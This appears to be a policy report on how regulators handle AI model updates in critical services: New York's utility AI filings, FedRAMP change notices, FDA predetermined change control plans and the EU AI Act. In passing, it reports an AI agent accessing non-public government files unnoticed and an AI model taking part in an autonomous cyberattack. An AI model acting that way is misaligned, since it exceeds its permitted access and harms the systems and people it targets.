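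Each utility had to file an inventory of its systems and a separate document on its policies by 16 November, unless the commission's secretary granted an extension. The inventory has to state each system's purpose and how much human oversight it has. The policy filing has to include "pre-deployment testing" and "override capabilities". National Grid told The News International that it would provide the inventory and pointed to its existing policies on customer data. As of early December, the trade press does not appear to have reported what any of the 12 utilities filed.

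The order requires only the two filings due in November. The commission's chair, Rory Christian, said that utilities would file twice a year, and news coverage presented this as part of the order. Dennis DiBari, who presented the order for the commission's staff, called the inventory "step zero" and said he would propose that utilities update it as new uses emerged.

The New York commission is asking utilities to describe their own AI practices, and nobody is yet checking the descriptions on site. Walton (2026), in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*, therefore makes the proceeding sound tougher than it is by calling it an audit. Utilities must file, because New York law lets the commission fine those that disobey its orders. But a utility that installed its AI assistant without testing it could comply by saying so.

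A utility that reported no way to override an AI system could still expect difficult questions and perhaps a more specific order, because the commission plans to judge the policies against each utility's legal duty to provide safe and reliable service. This duty covers more than cybersecurity, unlike the CIP standards, so the commission could ask about an assistant that gives wrong answers even if no attacker was involved.

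Other states may prefer to gather information first. An Arizona regulator opened an inquiry in March 2026, and the state scheduled an October workshop with four utilities and the Electric Power Research Institute. This is a sensible way to learn about a new technology, but companies with poor records have little reason to volunteer them.

DiBari's proposal for New York covers new uses of AI, so it might not cover a new model behind an existing assistant. Even developers can be slow to notice what their systems are doing. An OpenAI agent gained access to non-public files on an Australian government website on 18 June 2026, and OpenAI says it did not become aware of this until 11 August. A utility that rents an agent will usually know less about it than the developer does.

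If the commission requires regular updates, it should ask for each model's exact version and the dates of its last change and last test. It could then easily find any system changed since its last test.

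## Change notices for cloud services sold to US agencies

The US government has long had to keep approvals valid while products change. The General Services Administration's Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) certifies cloud services for federal agencies. Until 2026, suppliers normally needed an agency's permission before making a significant change to a certified service. Rules published in June 2026 usually require only a notice, and a supplier that adds a new AI model can give that notice two weeks after the change.

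### Permission before each change

FedRAMP's older method, Rev5, uses a fixed list of controls from a NIST catalogue, SP 800-53. The supplier writes a plan explaining how it meets each control, and an outside assessor tests whether it does. After approval, the supplier reports monthly on vulnerabilities and the assessor returns every year.

FedRAMP's *Significant Changes*, which the programme now keeps only for reference, describes how a supplier got permission for a change. If the Bureau of Reclamation used the control-room assistant at a dam, a new model would have gone through these steps:

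1. The supplier explains the change to the Bureau and analyses its effect on security.
2. An outside assessor plans the tests.
3. The Bureau approves the request and the test plan.
4. The supplier makes the change, and the assessor tests it.
5. The Bureau reviews the results. If it rejects them, the supplier must fix the problem or return to the previous version.

The last step gave agencies something close to a right to roll back changes, which neither GSA's AI clause nor the grid standards provide. But these tests, like those in the grid standards, covered security and not the quality of the model's advice.

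The process was also very slow. FedRAMP (2025) quotes a 2023 estimate by the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, that reviews often took 12 to 18 months for a new product and 4 to 12 months for a change request. FedRAMP's account is similar, though the group's members have an interest in faster approvals. In late 2024, nearly 90 services were waiting for authorisation, and a few overburdened agency teams were holding up changes for the whole government. At GPT-4o's pace of change, an agency waiting 4 to 12 months for a change would have fallen one to five versions behind. Many suppliers built separate government versions, which FedRAMP describes as less effective and more expensive than the commercial ones.

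### The notice rules

In 2024 OMB told FedRAMP to let suppliers "deploy changes and fixes at their own pace", without advance approval for each one. FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) announced in February that existing services could switch from requesting approval for changes to giving notice of them, but that suppliers would still need strict change management.

The Consolidated Rules for 2026, published on 24 June, make the switch compulsory. They also open a new route to certification, 20x, which relies more on automated checks than on written plans. Services seeking a 20x certificate have had to follow the notice rules since 4 July 2026. Services with Rev5 certificates must adopt the notice rules from 1 January 2027, with a grace period until 1 June. Some older services may therefore still need permission for changes in December 2026. FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*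 says the programme will accept no new Rev5 certifications from 11 June 2027 but will keep existing ones active until at least the end of 2028.

FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) sorts changes into four types. FedRAMP last amended the text in October, updating only the cross-references to the NIST controls.

| Type of change | What it covers | Notice | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
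| Routine recurring | Regular maintenance, such as ordinary patches | None | The supplier's reasons for choosing this type, which FedRAMP can ask to see |
| Adaptive | Less regular changes without substantial new security risks | Within 10 business days after finishing | The same, plus the notice, which must stay available for 12 months |
| Transformative | Changes with substantial new risks that need in-depth assessment | Initial plan 30 business days before starting and final plan 10 before; further notices within 5 business days after finishing and after checking the change | The same, plus updated user documentation within 30 business days |
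| Class change | Changes likely to move the whole service to another of FedRAMP's four assurance classes, A to D | Not allowed by notice | A new assessment |

Each notice must give the reason for the change, describe its effect on customers, and include an analysis of its effect on security or the business. The notice does not have to include a model's exact version or any test of the model's answers. In an emergency, the supplier can make even a transformative change first, but must send all the usual information and complete any assessment afterwards.

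### Who can object

An agency cannot veto a change. FedRAMP requires agencies to let certified services follow its rules, so the Bureau could not insist on approving each new model first. It can raise concerns with the supplier and FedRAMP. It can also withdraw its own authorisation, since a FedRAMP certificate only supports an agency's decision to use a service, but it would then lose the whole assistant.

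FedRAMP itself can make a supplier delay changes or submit them for approval if the supplier is under a corrective action plan.

According to the National Law Review, the earlier 2025 standard required suppliers to consult agencies before a transformative change, whereas the current rules only require suppliers to notify them.

Agencies also may not demand more information than FedRAMP requires, unless the agency's head or a delegate finds a "demonstrable need" and tells FedRAMP. Agencies can still ask general questions. It is unclear how this limit fits with GSA's AI clause, whose June draft required suppliers to explain how they had evaluated a new model.

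Suppliers must send change notices to FedRAMP and to every federal agency that uses the service, but customers outside the federal government are entitled to them only by agreement. A private utility could therefore buy the same certified assistant and not be told when the model changed. The generator manufacturer that lets an outside company's model read its defence drawings could be in the same position.

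### Which category a new model falls into

FedRAMP's examples of adaptive changes include "adding models to existing approved AI services", provided this does not expose federal data to new services. Its examples of transformative changes include a new AI capability that affects federal data differently, for instance by training on it. A new model version behind the control-room assistant would therefore normally be adaptive if the supplier hosts it in the same place and handles the data the same way. The old rules used the same example but required permission for adaptive changes.

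Suppose the supplier switches models on Monday 1 March 2027. The Bureau might not hear about it until 15 March. If staff ask 500 questions a day, they will have asked about 7,000 by then. A rise in the error rate from 1% to 2% would have produced about 70 extra wrong answers. If the change were transformative, the first notice would be due in mid-January.

The supplier makes the initial classification, and the text leaves it considerable room:

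- **Replacement.** The example is about adding a model. If the agency can keep using the old one, an addition does little harm. If the old model disappears, the closest example is a like-for-like swap of a component such as a database, which is also adaptive.
- **Frequent updates.** Routine changes include "normal fixes and improvements as part of a regular development cycle". A supplier that replaced its model every month could argue that this was routine and send no notice at all. The example about adding models counts against this reading, but the argument gets stronger the more often the model changes.
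- **Worse answers.** The rules apply only to changes likely to "substantively affect the security or privacy posture" of a system. A supplier could decide that a model giving worse advice about transformers affects neither.
- **New abilities.** If the new model can send emails or operate tools, the change looks transformative, because it may alter how customers use the service and create new security risks. The supplier still has to recognise this.

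FedRAMP can check these decisions later because the supplier must keep a record of its reasoning. But an agency that receives no notice is unlikely to know there is a decision to question.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 shows why adding a new model to an authorised service can matter to agencies. *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026) reported on 4 August that agencies could use the GPT-5.6 models through ChatGPT Enterprise, which FedRAMP had already authorised. Weeks earlier, one of the models had been involved in an autonomous cyberattack. If OpenAI treated the addition as adaptive, the rules would have allowed it to notify agencies up to two weeks after adding the models, although an agency might reasonably have wanted to see test results beforehand.

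### What the security indicators test

Under 20x, a supplier has to show that it meets "key security indicators", which are short statements of what a secure service should achieve. FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) lists 46, a few of them marked optional. The supplier designs its own checks and automates them where possible. For example, a program might compare the firewall's settings with the intended ones every hour and raise an alarm if they differ.

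FedRAMP uses the word "persistently" for this, though it is often called continuous validation. Under FedRAMP's definitions, "persistently" can include gaps and irregular intervals. An annual independent assessment must cover every indicator from 1 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *FedRAMP Lists Perplexity’s Platform as Class C Certified* (2026).

| Area | Example of an indicator | What it would do when the assistant's model changes |
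|---|---|---|
| Changes | The supplier logs and monitors modifications to the service | Should record the date of the switch |
| Network | Computers limit incoming and outgoing traffic | Restricts what a badly behaved model can reach from the supplier's data centre |
| Access | Each user or device can reach only what it needs | Keeps existing limits in place but does not test the model |
| Logging | A central, tamper-resistant system records events | May omit questions and answers, because the supplier lists which events to log |
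| Recovery | The supplier repeatedly tests whether it can recover from incidents | Could include restoring the old model, but does not have to |
| Suppliers | Automated monitoring looks for vulnerabilities in third-party software | Could reveal a known security flaw, but not worse answers |

None of the 46 indicators requires a supplier to test its model's outputs. The closest calls for automated testing of changes throughout deployment. Those tests could include 3,000 questions about switching procedures, but a supplier could also check only that the new model starts up and the login page still works.

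FedRAMP's other definitions have the same focus. "Drift" means a departure from the system's intended and assessed state, such as an unplanned change to its software or permissions, so a decline in the quality of a model's answers would not normally count. Suppliers must report incidents that affect the confidentiality or integrity of federal data, but a model's bad advice to an engineer would rarely qualify.

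The indicators cover hardening well but, like GSA's draft clause, only on the supplier's side. They also make rollback technically easier, because suppliers should deploy changes from version-controlled copies wherever reasonable. But they don't require a supplier to restore an old model when an agency asks, and the new notice rules omit the right agencies had under the older process.

FedRAMP is not to blame for all of this. Its certificate mainly shows that a service protects government data, and the programme stresses that the certificate is not a blanket acceptance of risk. An agency can judge the assistant's answers before first using it, but it cannot judge them again in time if it learns about a new model only after the change.

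### AI services approved so far

FedRAMP began giving priority to conversational AI services in August 2025. To qualify, a supplier had to keep customers' data separate, have either demand from at least five major agencies or a recommendation from the government's council of chief information officers, and be able to meet the 20x requirements within two months. None of the criteria concerned the accuracy of the model. ChatGPT Enterprise joined the priority list on 2 September, and completion of its authorisation at the lowest level was planned for early November. The government was shut down at that time, and FedRAMP could not meet suppliers.

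The 20x pilots were much faster than the old process. FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* reports 26 complete applications between 30 May and 18 August 2025, with the first authorisations in late July. A second pilot, for the moderate level, received 14 qualifying applications and by late April 2026 had authorised its first group of suppliers and six more.

Will (2026) reported in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* that Perplexity, which sells an AI search service, was the first company to complete the full process at Class C, roughly the old moderate level. Its listing is dated 28 October, 58 days after FedRAMP opened applications for that class. Under the old system, an agency could have waited more than 58 days for permission to change one feature.

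Suppliers that neglect their continuing duties can lose their certificates. Since July 2026, FedRAMP's public marketplace has also marked services that are "In Remediation" or under a corrective action plan, and each product page has a log of the certificate's history. Buyers outside government can consult the log without asking the supplier.

FedRAMP found that its 2025 messages about an emergency order on compromised Cisco devices "systematically failed to reach" suppliers because of poorly maintained inboxes and ticketing systems. It now requires suppliers to deal with its messages promptly and tests their inboxes every quarter. Change notices go from suppliers to agencies, and agencies are only advised to keep a shared inbox for messages from FedRAMP. A notice about a new model could easily go unread in the account of someone who has changed jobs.

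### Whether automated checks measure the right things

One objection to 20x is that it favors what a computer can easily measure, such as an hourly count of open network ports, over what it can't, such as whether a supplier's engineers understand their own system. Suppliers also design the checks, so they have an incentive to choose ones they will pass. The pilots give this objection some support. At the lowest level, FedRAMP accepted suppliers' statements about their general security budgets or staff numbers as evidence. In the second pilot, assessors were unsure how deep and broad their testing should be.

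FedRAMP replies that the old method was worse, and that 20x frees security teams from "the tyranny of checkbox compliance". It planned to ask for stronger evidence at the moderate level, such as automated proof that security staff take part in everyday operations. It also says that suppliers must follow more than 150 rules besides the indicators, and that assessors must verify every rule in each independent assessment.

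This is a good reply for the hosting environment. Open ports and excessive permissions are common ways for attackers to get in, and a daily check is better than a plan that someone reads once a year. The reply does not address the quality of a model's answers, which is much harder to measure. FedRAMP also tells assessors not to enforce "ghost rules", which are requirements that do not appear in its published text. This protects suppliers from arbitrary demands, but it also means that an assessor who believes a new model's answers need fresh tests cannot insist on them.

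FedRAMP could fix much of this by giving model replacements their own category. The supplier would name the exact old and new versions and give ten business days' notice. It would also keep the old model available, up to a fixed limit, until an agency had run its own tests. Urgent security fixes could still use the emergency exception. This would be far quicker than the old approval process, and suppliers that sell through GSA may already have to give some customers 30 days' notice.

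## Pre-approved updates for AI medical devices in the United States

Makers of AI medical devices can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, to authorise a device together with a list of future changes and the tests each change must pass. The FDA calls this a predetermined change control plan. If a later update is on the list and passes its tests, the manufacturer can release it without going back to the FDA.

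Health care and public health is one of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors. The country needs working hospitals in an epidemic or after an attack, and the CrowdStrike crash showed that one supplier's update can disrupt hundreds of them at once. A faulty skin-cancer app would harm some patients but not endanger the whole sector, whereas the same fault in a patient monitor used by a thousand intensive care units might.

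### The legal basis

An AI device can reach the American market in three main ways:

- **Premarket approval**, for the riskiest devices, requires evidence that the device is safe and effective.
- **510(k) clearance** requires the manufacturer to show that the device is substantially equivalent to a "predicate", a device already legally on sale.
- **De Novo classification** is for new kinds of low- or moderate-risk device that have no predicate.

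A later change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally needs another submission. The FDA aims to decide on a 510(k) within 90 days, not counting the time the manufacturer takes to answer questions. A company that retrained its model every three months would therefore always be waiting for a decision.

Congress provided a way around this in December 2022, when it added section 515C to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under the section, now codified in the U.S. Code as *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 360e–4*, a manufacturer needs no new application for a change that is "consistent with" an authorised plan. The device must be safe and effective without the planned changes. The FDA may set performance requirements for the changes and require notice if the device does not work as intended.

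The law also prevents a series of small changes to one device from lowering the standard for others. A competitor seeking 510(k) clearance must compare its device with the version of the existing device that the FDA reviewed, not one the manufacturer later changed under its plan.

The FDA accepted some plans before Congress acted. In February 2020 it authorised Caption Guidance, software that helps a nurse without ultrasound training take usable pictures of the heart, along with a plan for later changes. Healthcare Dive reports that the FDA has since authorised plans through all three routes. Section 515C covers all kinds of devices, and the FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* lists guidance on plans for devices in general among the documents the agency meant to finalise.

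### What a plan contains

The FDA explains what it wants in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). It reissued the guidance in August 2025, and the 2025 version, which is the current one, has the same three parts:

1. **The description of modifications** lists each planned change and the performance the changed device should reach.
2. **The modification protocol** explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update.
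3. **The impact assessment** weighs the benefits and risks of each change, both alone and combined with the others.

In the December 2024 text, the FDA asks that the description cover only a "limited number" of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. Suitable changes include retraining on new data to improve accuracy, accepting images from another make of scanner, and adapting the model to a group of patients for whom data used to be scarce. A change must keep the device within its intended use. The manufacturer must also state how often it expects to update the device, whether software will make the changes automatically, and whether every hospital will get the same version.

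In the protocol, the FDA wants the manufacturer to keep its test data away from the people who train the model. It also wants the manufacturer to compare each new version with both the original and the most recent one, because small losses add up. If each update lowered the share of sick patients a device detects by 2 percentage points, five updates would take it from 90% to 80%, but a manufacturer that compared each version only with the one before would see just a small drop each time.

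The guidance is only advice, and a manufacturer may propose another approach. The plan becomes enforceable once the FDA authorises it, and the authorisation letter lists the plan's title and version number. The manufacturer therefore helps write a rule it must later follow. This makes the rule fit the product better than a general standard could, though the manufacturer has an interest in setting limits it can easily meet.

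### An update to a patient monitor

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software for intensive care units. It reads a patient's heart signals, blood pressure and oxygen level, and sounds an alarm when the patient becomes unstable. Under its plan, the manufacturer may retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as the new version's sensitivity, the share of unstable patients it catches, stays within a set margin of the original's.

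The FDA leaves the numbers blank. Suppose the original model catches 90% of unstable patients and the margin for lost sensitivity is 3 percentage points. The retrained model catches 89% and raises a third fewer false alarms. Whether it passes depends on the size of the test. If the manufacturer tried each version on 1,000 different unstable patients, the 95% confidence interval for the change in sensitivity would run from about −3.7 to +1.7 points. The update would fail because the true loss could exceed the margin. With 2,000 patients for each version, the lower end of the interval would be about −2.9 points, and the update would pass.

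| Result | What the manufacturer has to do |
|---|---|
| The update passes every test | Record the change, update the labelling and tell users; no new submission |
| The update misses the limit on sensitivity | Record the failure and not release it; test again only if the cause lay outside the plan |
| The update passes, but the manufacturer used a different method from the planned one to decide which patients were really unstable | Make a new submission before release |
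| The new model can also predict instability before it starts, and the manufacturer wants to advertise this | Make a new submission before release |

The third row, adapted from the FDA's example of ventilator software, shows how strictly the agency reads these plans. The change was on the list and the results may have been excellent, but the manufacturer had not followed the agreed method. This strictness is sensible because a company that can choose its method after seeing the data can usually find one that its product passes.

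Neither the grid standards nor FedRAMP's rules require a test like this of a new model's answers.

### Notice, monitoring and rollback

The FDA recommends that a device's labelling mention the plan and warn users that updates may change how the device performs. As the manufacturer makes changes, it should describe them, summarise the supporting data and explain how it will inform users, for instance through a version history. The public summary of the authorisation should describe the planned changes and the tests. Manufacturers may leave out trade secrets, so a hospital may not see every detail the FDA saw.

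The December 2024 text sets no minimum notice period. In an appendix, the FDA suggests questions for manufacturers to consider, including whether users can read the new labelling before an update or opt out of it, and how users will see the version number when they review the device's results. The FDA also suggests considering whether the manufacturer will run old patient data through the new model and tell people if the result would have been meaningfully different. A hospital would want to know this because a patient whom the old version passed as healthy may still need treatment.

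The FDA expects manufacturers to monitor a device's performance after each update. It asks about harm to patients, weaker performance in particular groups, and wrong diagnoses not serious enough to count as reportable events.

The only question about rollback, at the end of the appendix, is whether there will be "criteria and/or a plan" for returning devices to a previous version. A manufacturer could apparently answer no if it had a good reason. If it answers yes and writes the procedure into its authorised plan, it must follow that procedure. The manufacturer of the patient monitor could, for example, promise to restore the old version within 24 hours if false alarms doubled at any hospital.

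The guidance is weaker on audit logs. Manufacturers must keep records of design changes and approvals, but the FDA does not ask them to preserve each patient's readings and the device's response. If a monitor failed to sound an alarm, an investigator could probably learn which version it was running, but might have to rely on the hospital's own records to find out what data the monitor had received.

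### Security patches and component lists

Section 524B of the same act, also from December 2022, covers "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and have features that an attacker could exploit. Anyone seeking authorisation for one must:

- give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after the device goes on sale, including how outsiders can report them
- maintain processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure
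- release patches on a regular, justified schedule, and as soon as possible for critical flaws that could cause uncontrolled risks
- provide a software bill of materials that lists commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components

These duties apply to submissions made since 29 March 2023, so they may not apply to an older scanner until its manufacturer needs a new authorisation. The FDA reissued its cybersecurity guidance in early February 2026, just after new rules on manufacturers' quality systems took effect. According to NSF's *FDA Updates Cybersecurity Guidance* (2026), the revision mainly replaced references to the old rules and added no technical requirements.

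The FDA has long advised that a change made solely to strengthen cybersecurity usually needs no new 510(k), which helps keep careful approval from delaying urgent patches. The manufacturer of the patient monitor could therefore fix a vulnerability in its login software within days, and follow the slower procedure in its plan when it retrains the model. A security fix that also changes the model's answers is harder to classify. Anthropic's new filter for Fable 5, which blocked some harmless requests along with dangerous ones, would probably have needed performance tests if it had been part of a medical device.

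Section 524B is stronger on hardening than most federal rules on AI because it covers the product as well as the supplier's computers. But it binds the manufacturer, so the hospital still has to install the patches and separate the device from the rest of its network. The section also does not specify whether a model's weights count as a software component. A bill of materials might therefore list every programming library in a product but omit the AI model.

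### How the FDA enforces these rules

The FDA has the most power before a device is first sold. It can refuse to accept a submission that lacks the information section 524B requires. For the riskiest devices, it must refuse to approve a plan if the manufacturer's methods or facilities do not meet its quality rules. For a 510(k) device, it may withhold clearance if breaches of those rules are substantially likely to create a serious health risk. FDA Law Blog's *Small Change* (2025) asks whether the agency would also reject a plan from a company that inspectors had found careless about design changes. The agency probably should, since the plan relies on the company to control its own changes. If the FDA and the manufacturer cannot agree on a plan, the FDA can authorise the device without one.

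Departing from the plan once a device is on sale generally makes the device "adulterated" and "misbranded", which here means, roughly, that the changed device lacks the authorisation it needs. Selling it is illegal, and the government can seize the devices or ask a court to stop the sales. Failing to provide the security processes and patches that section 524B requires is also a prohibited act. These penalties are much harsher than any that a federal agency faces for missing a deadline to fix its own computers.

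The weakness is that the manufacturer evaluates its own updates. The FDA does not see the results before each release and does not intend to re-evaluate earlier updates when the company next makes a submission. An inspector can examine the records, but a careless test might go unnoticed until then. Even so, this is much better than the secure-software attestation, because a manufacturer that has agreed to stay within 3 percentage points cannot later argue that a loss of 5 points was good enough.

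### General-purpose language models

The patient monitor is well suited to a plan because it performs one task, a doctor can usually tell whether it did so correctly, and the manufacturer trains the model. A hospital assistant built on another company's language model may have none of these advantages.

Suppose a small company sells software that reads a patient's notes and suggests possible diagnoses, using a model from a large AI developer. The developer replaces the model without explaining what it changed. The company cannot describe the new training data or show that its test cases were not in it. It also cannot easily list the changes in advance, because the developer decides them. An update might improve the model's advice on heart disease but worsen its advice on rare infections.

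Updates that add new abilities are another difficulty. In the FDA's example, the manufacturer has to return to the agency if it wants to advertise that the monitor can predict instability. But a language model may start offering treatment advice after an update without anyone having planned or advertised it. The manufacturer would have to test for abilities the product should not have as well as those it should.

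The small company could still reasonably adapt the method by renting a fixed version and listing one planned change, a move to a named successor that passes a set of clinical tests and gains no new tools or uses. This would suit software that turns radiology reports into a standard format, because the company could check thousands of outputs. A chatbot that answers any medical question would be unsuitable, since no list of tests could cover everything patients might ask. The FDA would also have to accept a plan that describes the required results in detail but includes little about how the developer trained the new model, which is a considerable departure from the 2024 text.

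The FDA's digital health advisory committee discussed generative AI at its first meeting in 2024 and digital mental health devices in 2025, according to MedTech Dive. Malek's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes the agency's request on 30 September 2025 for practical ways to measure how AI devices, including generative ones, perform in use.

On 18 August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI devices, which it said "may introduce unique risks" compared with traditional software and other AI devices. The paper does not change the rules. Lenz (2026) explains in *Regulating a Moving Target* that it is neither draft nor final guidance, and that it asks 26 questions about risk, evaluation, monitoring, model developers and AI agents. To assess risk, the FDA proposes considering how independently a device acts and how much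 harm a wrong output could do. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports this approach but wants the FDA to refine it.

Two proposals in the paper bear on replaced models. One is to evaluate a device's competence in a way partly inspired by how hospitals and licensing bodies assess doctors, according to *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating genAI devices* from RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation. Broad exams may suit a model with many uses better than a single accuracy score. But a device could have an entirely different model a month after its exam, while a doctor's knowledge would change little in that time. The device would need to retake the exam after every replacement, with questions that the FDA kept secret.

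Under the other proposal, a model's developer could send the FDA confidential information about the model in a "device master file", and device makers could rely on it without seeing it. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that filing this information would not authorise the model for any medical use, and that each device maker would still have to show that its own product was safe and effective. Device master files could solve the problem of secrecy, but they would solve the problem of updates only if the developer also had to report each new version before releasing it and keep the old one available while device makers ran their tests. A developer that earns little from medicine might not bother to file.

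The comment period closed on 19 October. According to RAPS's *GenAI*, the FDA received more than 500 comments with widely varying advice. For now, a company that puts a language model in a medical device must follow the existing rules, which in practice favour a fixed version of the model. An AI assistant that schedules hospital appointments or drafts bills is generally not a medical device, so its supplier needs neither FDA authorisation nor a plan.

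Other regulators are adopting the method. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that the International Medical Device Regulators Forum has finalised principles for such plans. The European Union's AI Act has a similar provision for changes that a supplier planned in advance. An electric utility could also write a plan into its contract for the control-room assistant. The contract might let the supplier replace the model if the new one gets no more than 1% of 3,000 agreed questions wrong and gains no new permissions, and if the old one stays available for 60 days. The utility would have to judge whether those limits were strict enough, as the FDA does for medical devices, and would need someone on its staff who knew how.

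## The European Union's AI Act and Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union (EU) has included the idea of planned changes in a general law on AI, the AI Act of 2024. The Act requires a supplier of "high-risk" AI to reassess its system after a "substantial modification", which can include a new model. Few American rules outside medicine require as much. But the duty does not apply to critical infrastructure until 2 December 2027, and it may not cover the control-room assistant at all. A second law, the Cyber Resilience Act, sets security requirements for software and connected equipment, and most of it applies from 11 December 2027.

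Both laws apply directly in all 27 member states. An American company that sells its product in the EU has to follow them too.

### The dates after the "digital omnibus"

The high-risk duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the European Commission published a package of proposed changes to the EU's digital laws on 19 November 2025. The AI part would have tied the start to the readiness of technical standards, with a final deadline. The Parliament and the member states' governments chose fixed dates instead. Their text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect on 27 July, six days before the original start date.

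| Date | What starts to apply | Law |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI; a duty to train staff, which the omnibus has since softened | AI Act |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models | AI Act |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties, such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI | AI Act |
| 11 September 2026 | Reporting of exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents | Cyber Resilience Act |
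| 2 December 2026 | Marking of AI-generated content by products on sale before August 2026; new bans on AI-made sexual images | AI Act |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses, including critical infrastructure | AI Act |
| 11 December 2027 | Most security requirements for products | Cyber Resilience Act |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | AI Act |

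The duties already in force do little to help an operator worried about its model being replaced. The delay did not affect most of the transparency rules, according to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, so the supplier of the control-room assistant must make clear to staff that they are talking to a machine. The utility must support its staff in learning about AI. The most useful duty requires developers of general-purpose models to keep their documentation up to date for companies that build on those models. This should cover a new version, but developers do not have to provide the documents before the switch.

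High-risk AI systems that reach the market before December 2027 are exempt from the new duties until their design undergoes "significant changes". A supplier that sells one copy of a system in November 2027 can go on selling the same type and model for years without complying. The law does not define "significant changes", but replacing the entire AI model would probably qualify. A supplier might therefore keep an old AI model in service to preserve the exemption, even if it had a better one ready. Systems intended for public authorities lose the exemption on 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

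### When AI in critical infrastructure is high-risk

Annex III of the AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI. Its second point covers AI used as a "safety component" in running road traffic or critical digital infrastructure, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. An AI system that schedules repairs therefore does not become high-risk merely because a power company uses it.

The omnibus rewrote the definition of a safety component because the European Union considered the old one unclear and likely to catch too many systems. A component now qualifies if it meets either of these tests:

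- its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property
- its failure or malfunction endangers people's health and safety or property

The supplier decides the intended purpose and states it in the instructions and sales material. AI used only for non-safety aspects of user assistance, efficiency or convenience does not count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

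A system that monitors the pressure sensors in a town's gas network and warns staff before the pressure becomes dangerous clearly qualifies, because its purpose is to prevent accidents. The original Act gives a similar example of a system that monitors water pressure. It also excludes components used solely for cybersecurity, so a program like CrowdStrike's Falcon would probably not be high-risk on a utility's computers, although the new wording about failures makes this less certain.

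The control-room assistant is much harder to classify, as it is under the American grid standards, because it does no harm by stopping but a wrong answer could get an engineer killed. If it only finds and quotes procedures, its supplier can probably argue that it is not a safety component. That argument is weaker if the assistant drafts the switching steps, because staff under pressure are likely to follow them.

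A safety component on the Act's list can still avoid the high-risk requirements if its supplier decides that it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares material for a human assessment. The supplier must write down its reasons and register the system in an EU database. But a supplier that decides its product is not a safety component does not have to do either, so a regulator may never learn that the product's classification was in question.

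The Commission had until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines with examples of AI systems that are and are not high-risk. According to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, the guidelines were still in draft when the omnibus appeared in July.

A utility can also take on the supplier's legal duties by accident. This happens if it starts using the assistant to decide whether a line is safe to touch, and that use makes the system high-risk. The original supplier must then help with documents and access for testing, unless it clearly stated that customers were not to turn its product into a high-risk system, as a careful supplier will do in every contract.

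### Testing, logs and human oversight

*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended text, sets out the duties for high-risk systems. In the Act, the "provider" is the supplier of the system and the "deployer" is the organisation using it.

Suppliers must test a system before they sell it, using metrics and probability thresholds set in advance. They must also declare its accuracy in the instructions and keep its performance consistent throughout its life. If the gas monitor's supplier declares that the system catches 98% of dangerous pressure rises, replacing its model with one that catches 94% makes the instructions false. But the Act requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the supplier proposes the number.

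Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically over their lifetime. The logs must help people identify dangerous situations and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The Act lists what logs must contain for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. It has no such list for critical infrastructure, so it does not expressly require those logs to include questions, answers or model versions. But a log without the model version would do little to help identify a substantial modification, and a regulator could reasonably reject it.

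Articles 19 and 26 require the supplier and the operator to keep the logs they control for at least six months, about twice as long as American control centres must generally keep their security logs. Six months may still be too short if an investigator wants to compare a system's behaviour in January with its behaviour the previous spring, after an update. If the supplier rents its model from another company, that company may hold some of the records, and the operator's access to them would depend on the contracts between the companies.

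The AI Act's rules on fallback are surprisingly lenient. Article 15 requires a system to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. The supplier may achieve this with backups or fail-safe plans, but it does not have to keep an old model. A supplier that discovers its system breaches the Act must act immediately, but it can choose to repair, disable or withdraw the system. Restoring an earlier model would be one way to repair the gas monitor, but the supplier could also comply by switching the monitor off.

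Article 15 of the AI Act requires the supplier to protect the system against outsiders who try to change how it works, including through poisoned training data and inputs designed to fool the model. The Act does not tell operators how to arrange their networks, but it does require them to follow the supplier's instructions. If those instructions forbid connecting the system to valve controllers, a utility that connects it anyway breaks the law.

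Article 14 requires AI systems to be designed for human oversight. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, ignore or reverse that output, and stop the system safely with a button or something similar. The Act specifically mentions the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine, and it requires operators to assign oversight to people with enough training and authority. These requirements are stronger than the American advice on human approval because a regulator can enforce them. But the Act sets no notice period before a model is replaced, so staff may have no time to learn the new model's limits.

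### The supplier certifies its own system

For critical infrastructure, the supplier carries out the whole assessment. Annex VI describes the procedure, which has three parts:

1. The supplier checks that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, including its procedure for handling modifications.
2. It examines its own technical documents to decide whether the AI system complies.
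3. It checks that its design process and its plan for monitoring the system after sale match those documents.

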